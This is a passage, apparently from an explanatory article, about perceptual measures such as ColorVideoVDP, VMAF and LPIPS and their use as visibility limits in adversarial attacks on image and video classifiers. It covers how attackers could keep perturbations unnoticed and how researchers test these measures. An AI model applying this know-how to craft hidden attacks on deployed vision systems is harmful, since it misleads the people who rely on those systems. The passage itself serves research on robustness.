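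ColorVideoVDP predicted people's judgements substantially better than the next-best measure, VMAF. VMAF is partly based on the average absolute difference between consecutive frames, which is calculated much like roughness. Mantiuk and colleagues write that LPIPS became popular despite "underwhelming performance" on datasets of picture quality, but *Beyond Vulnerabilities* describes it as closer to human perception than traditional measures. Both claims can be right, because LPIPS may do better on some kinds of damage than on others.

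The program doesn't model what attracts attention, how sensitivity changes towards the corner of the eye, or what happens when the eyes move, so it wouldn't predict the phantom array or explain why people overlook a change in a dull part of the scene.

### When an attack optimises the measure

Goodhart's law applies to vision models too, since a search can find changes that are more visible than the models predict. More detailed models should leave fewer such changes, but they don't rule them out. Many of these models are neural networks, which attackers already know how to fool. For example, Shumitskaya and colleagues' attack raised the scores given by programs that rate video quality.

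LPIPS seems to have predicted visibility fairly well in one test. Two of the seven attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment searched within an LPIPS limit, and the correlation of 0.94 includes them. At a given level of visibility to people, these two attacks fooled classifiers more often than the other five. Even a classifier trained to resist them got only 8.2% of pictures right under one attack and none under the other. The attacks apparently exploited weaknesses in the classifiers more than in LPIPS. Still, an average over many pictures could hide some that had a low LPIPS distance but looked obviously wrong.

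An attacker can calculate LPIPS with the classifier under attack or with a separate network. Using the classifier makes the measure depend on the same responses that the attack manipulates. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet as a separate network in their main tests, partly for this reason and partly because it best matched people's judgments.

Using LPIPS as a limit also takes more computation. An ordinary 40-step attack needs 40 forward and 40 backward passes through a network. The stronger LPIPS attack needs about 600 forward and 400 backward passes for the same number of steps, because it uses two networks and repeats the search with five different penalties.

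Attacks designed for low visibility can go unnoticed when tested on people. *IAP* accounts for visibility both in placing an adversarial patch and in altering the pixels there. Participants rarely picked out the result, although most were familiar with adversarial examples.

ColorVideoVDP is differentiable, so an attacker could use it as a penalty in place of thickness and roughness. Memory would be the main obstacle. Sixty frames of 4K video contain almost 500 million pixels, too many for Mantiuk and colleagues to process at once during training, so they used half-second clips. But the clips that Pony and colleagues attacked contain only about 4.5 million pixels, so memory should be much less of a problem.

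An attacker might then exploit the program's treatment of large differences by packing the perturbation into a few very strong spots, which viewers would notice immediately. Mantiuk and colleagues limited how much any one spot can add to the score, so that a few extreme differences wouldn't dominate it. Once the contrast at a spot differs by more than about 14 times the threshold, increasing the difference adds less and less to the score.

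Vision scientists find such failures with a method called maximum differentiation. They keep one measure constant, search for the pictures that score best and worst on another, and show both to observers. If people see no difference in quality between the two, the second measure has failed. For video, a researcher could keep roughness and thickness fixed, search for the tints that ColorVideoVDP scores highest and lowest, and ask viewers which one flickers more. To test roughness, the researcher would instead keep the ColorVideoVDP score fixed and search for the tints with the highest and lowest roughness.
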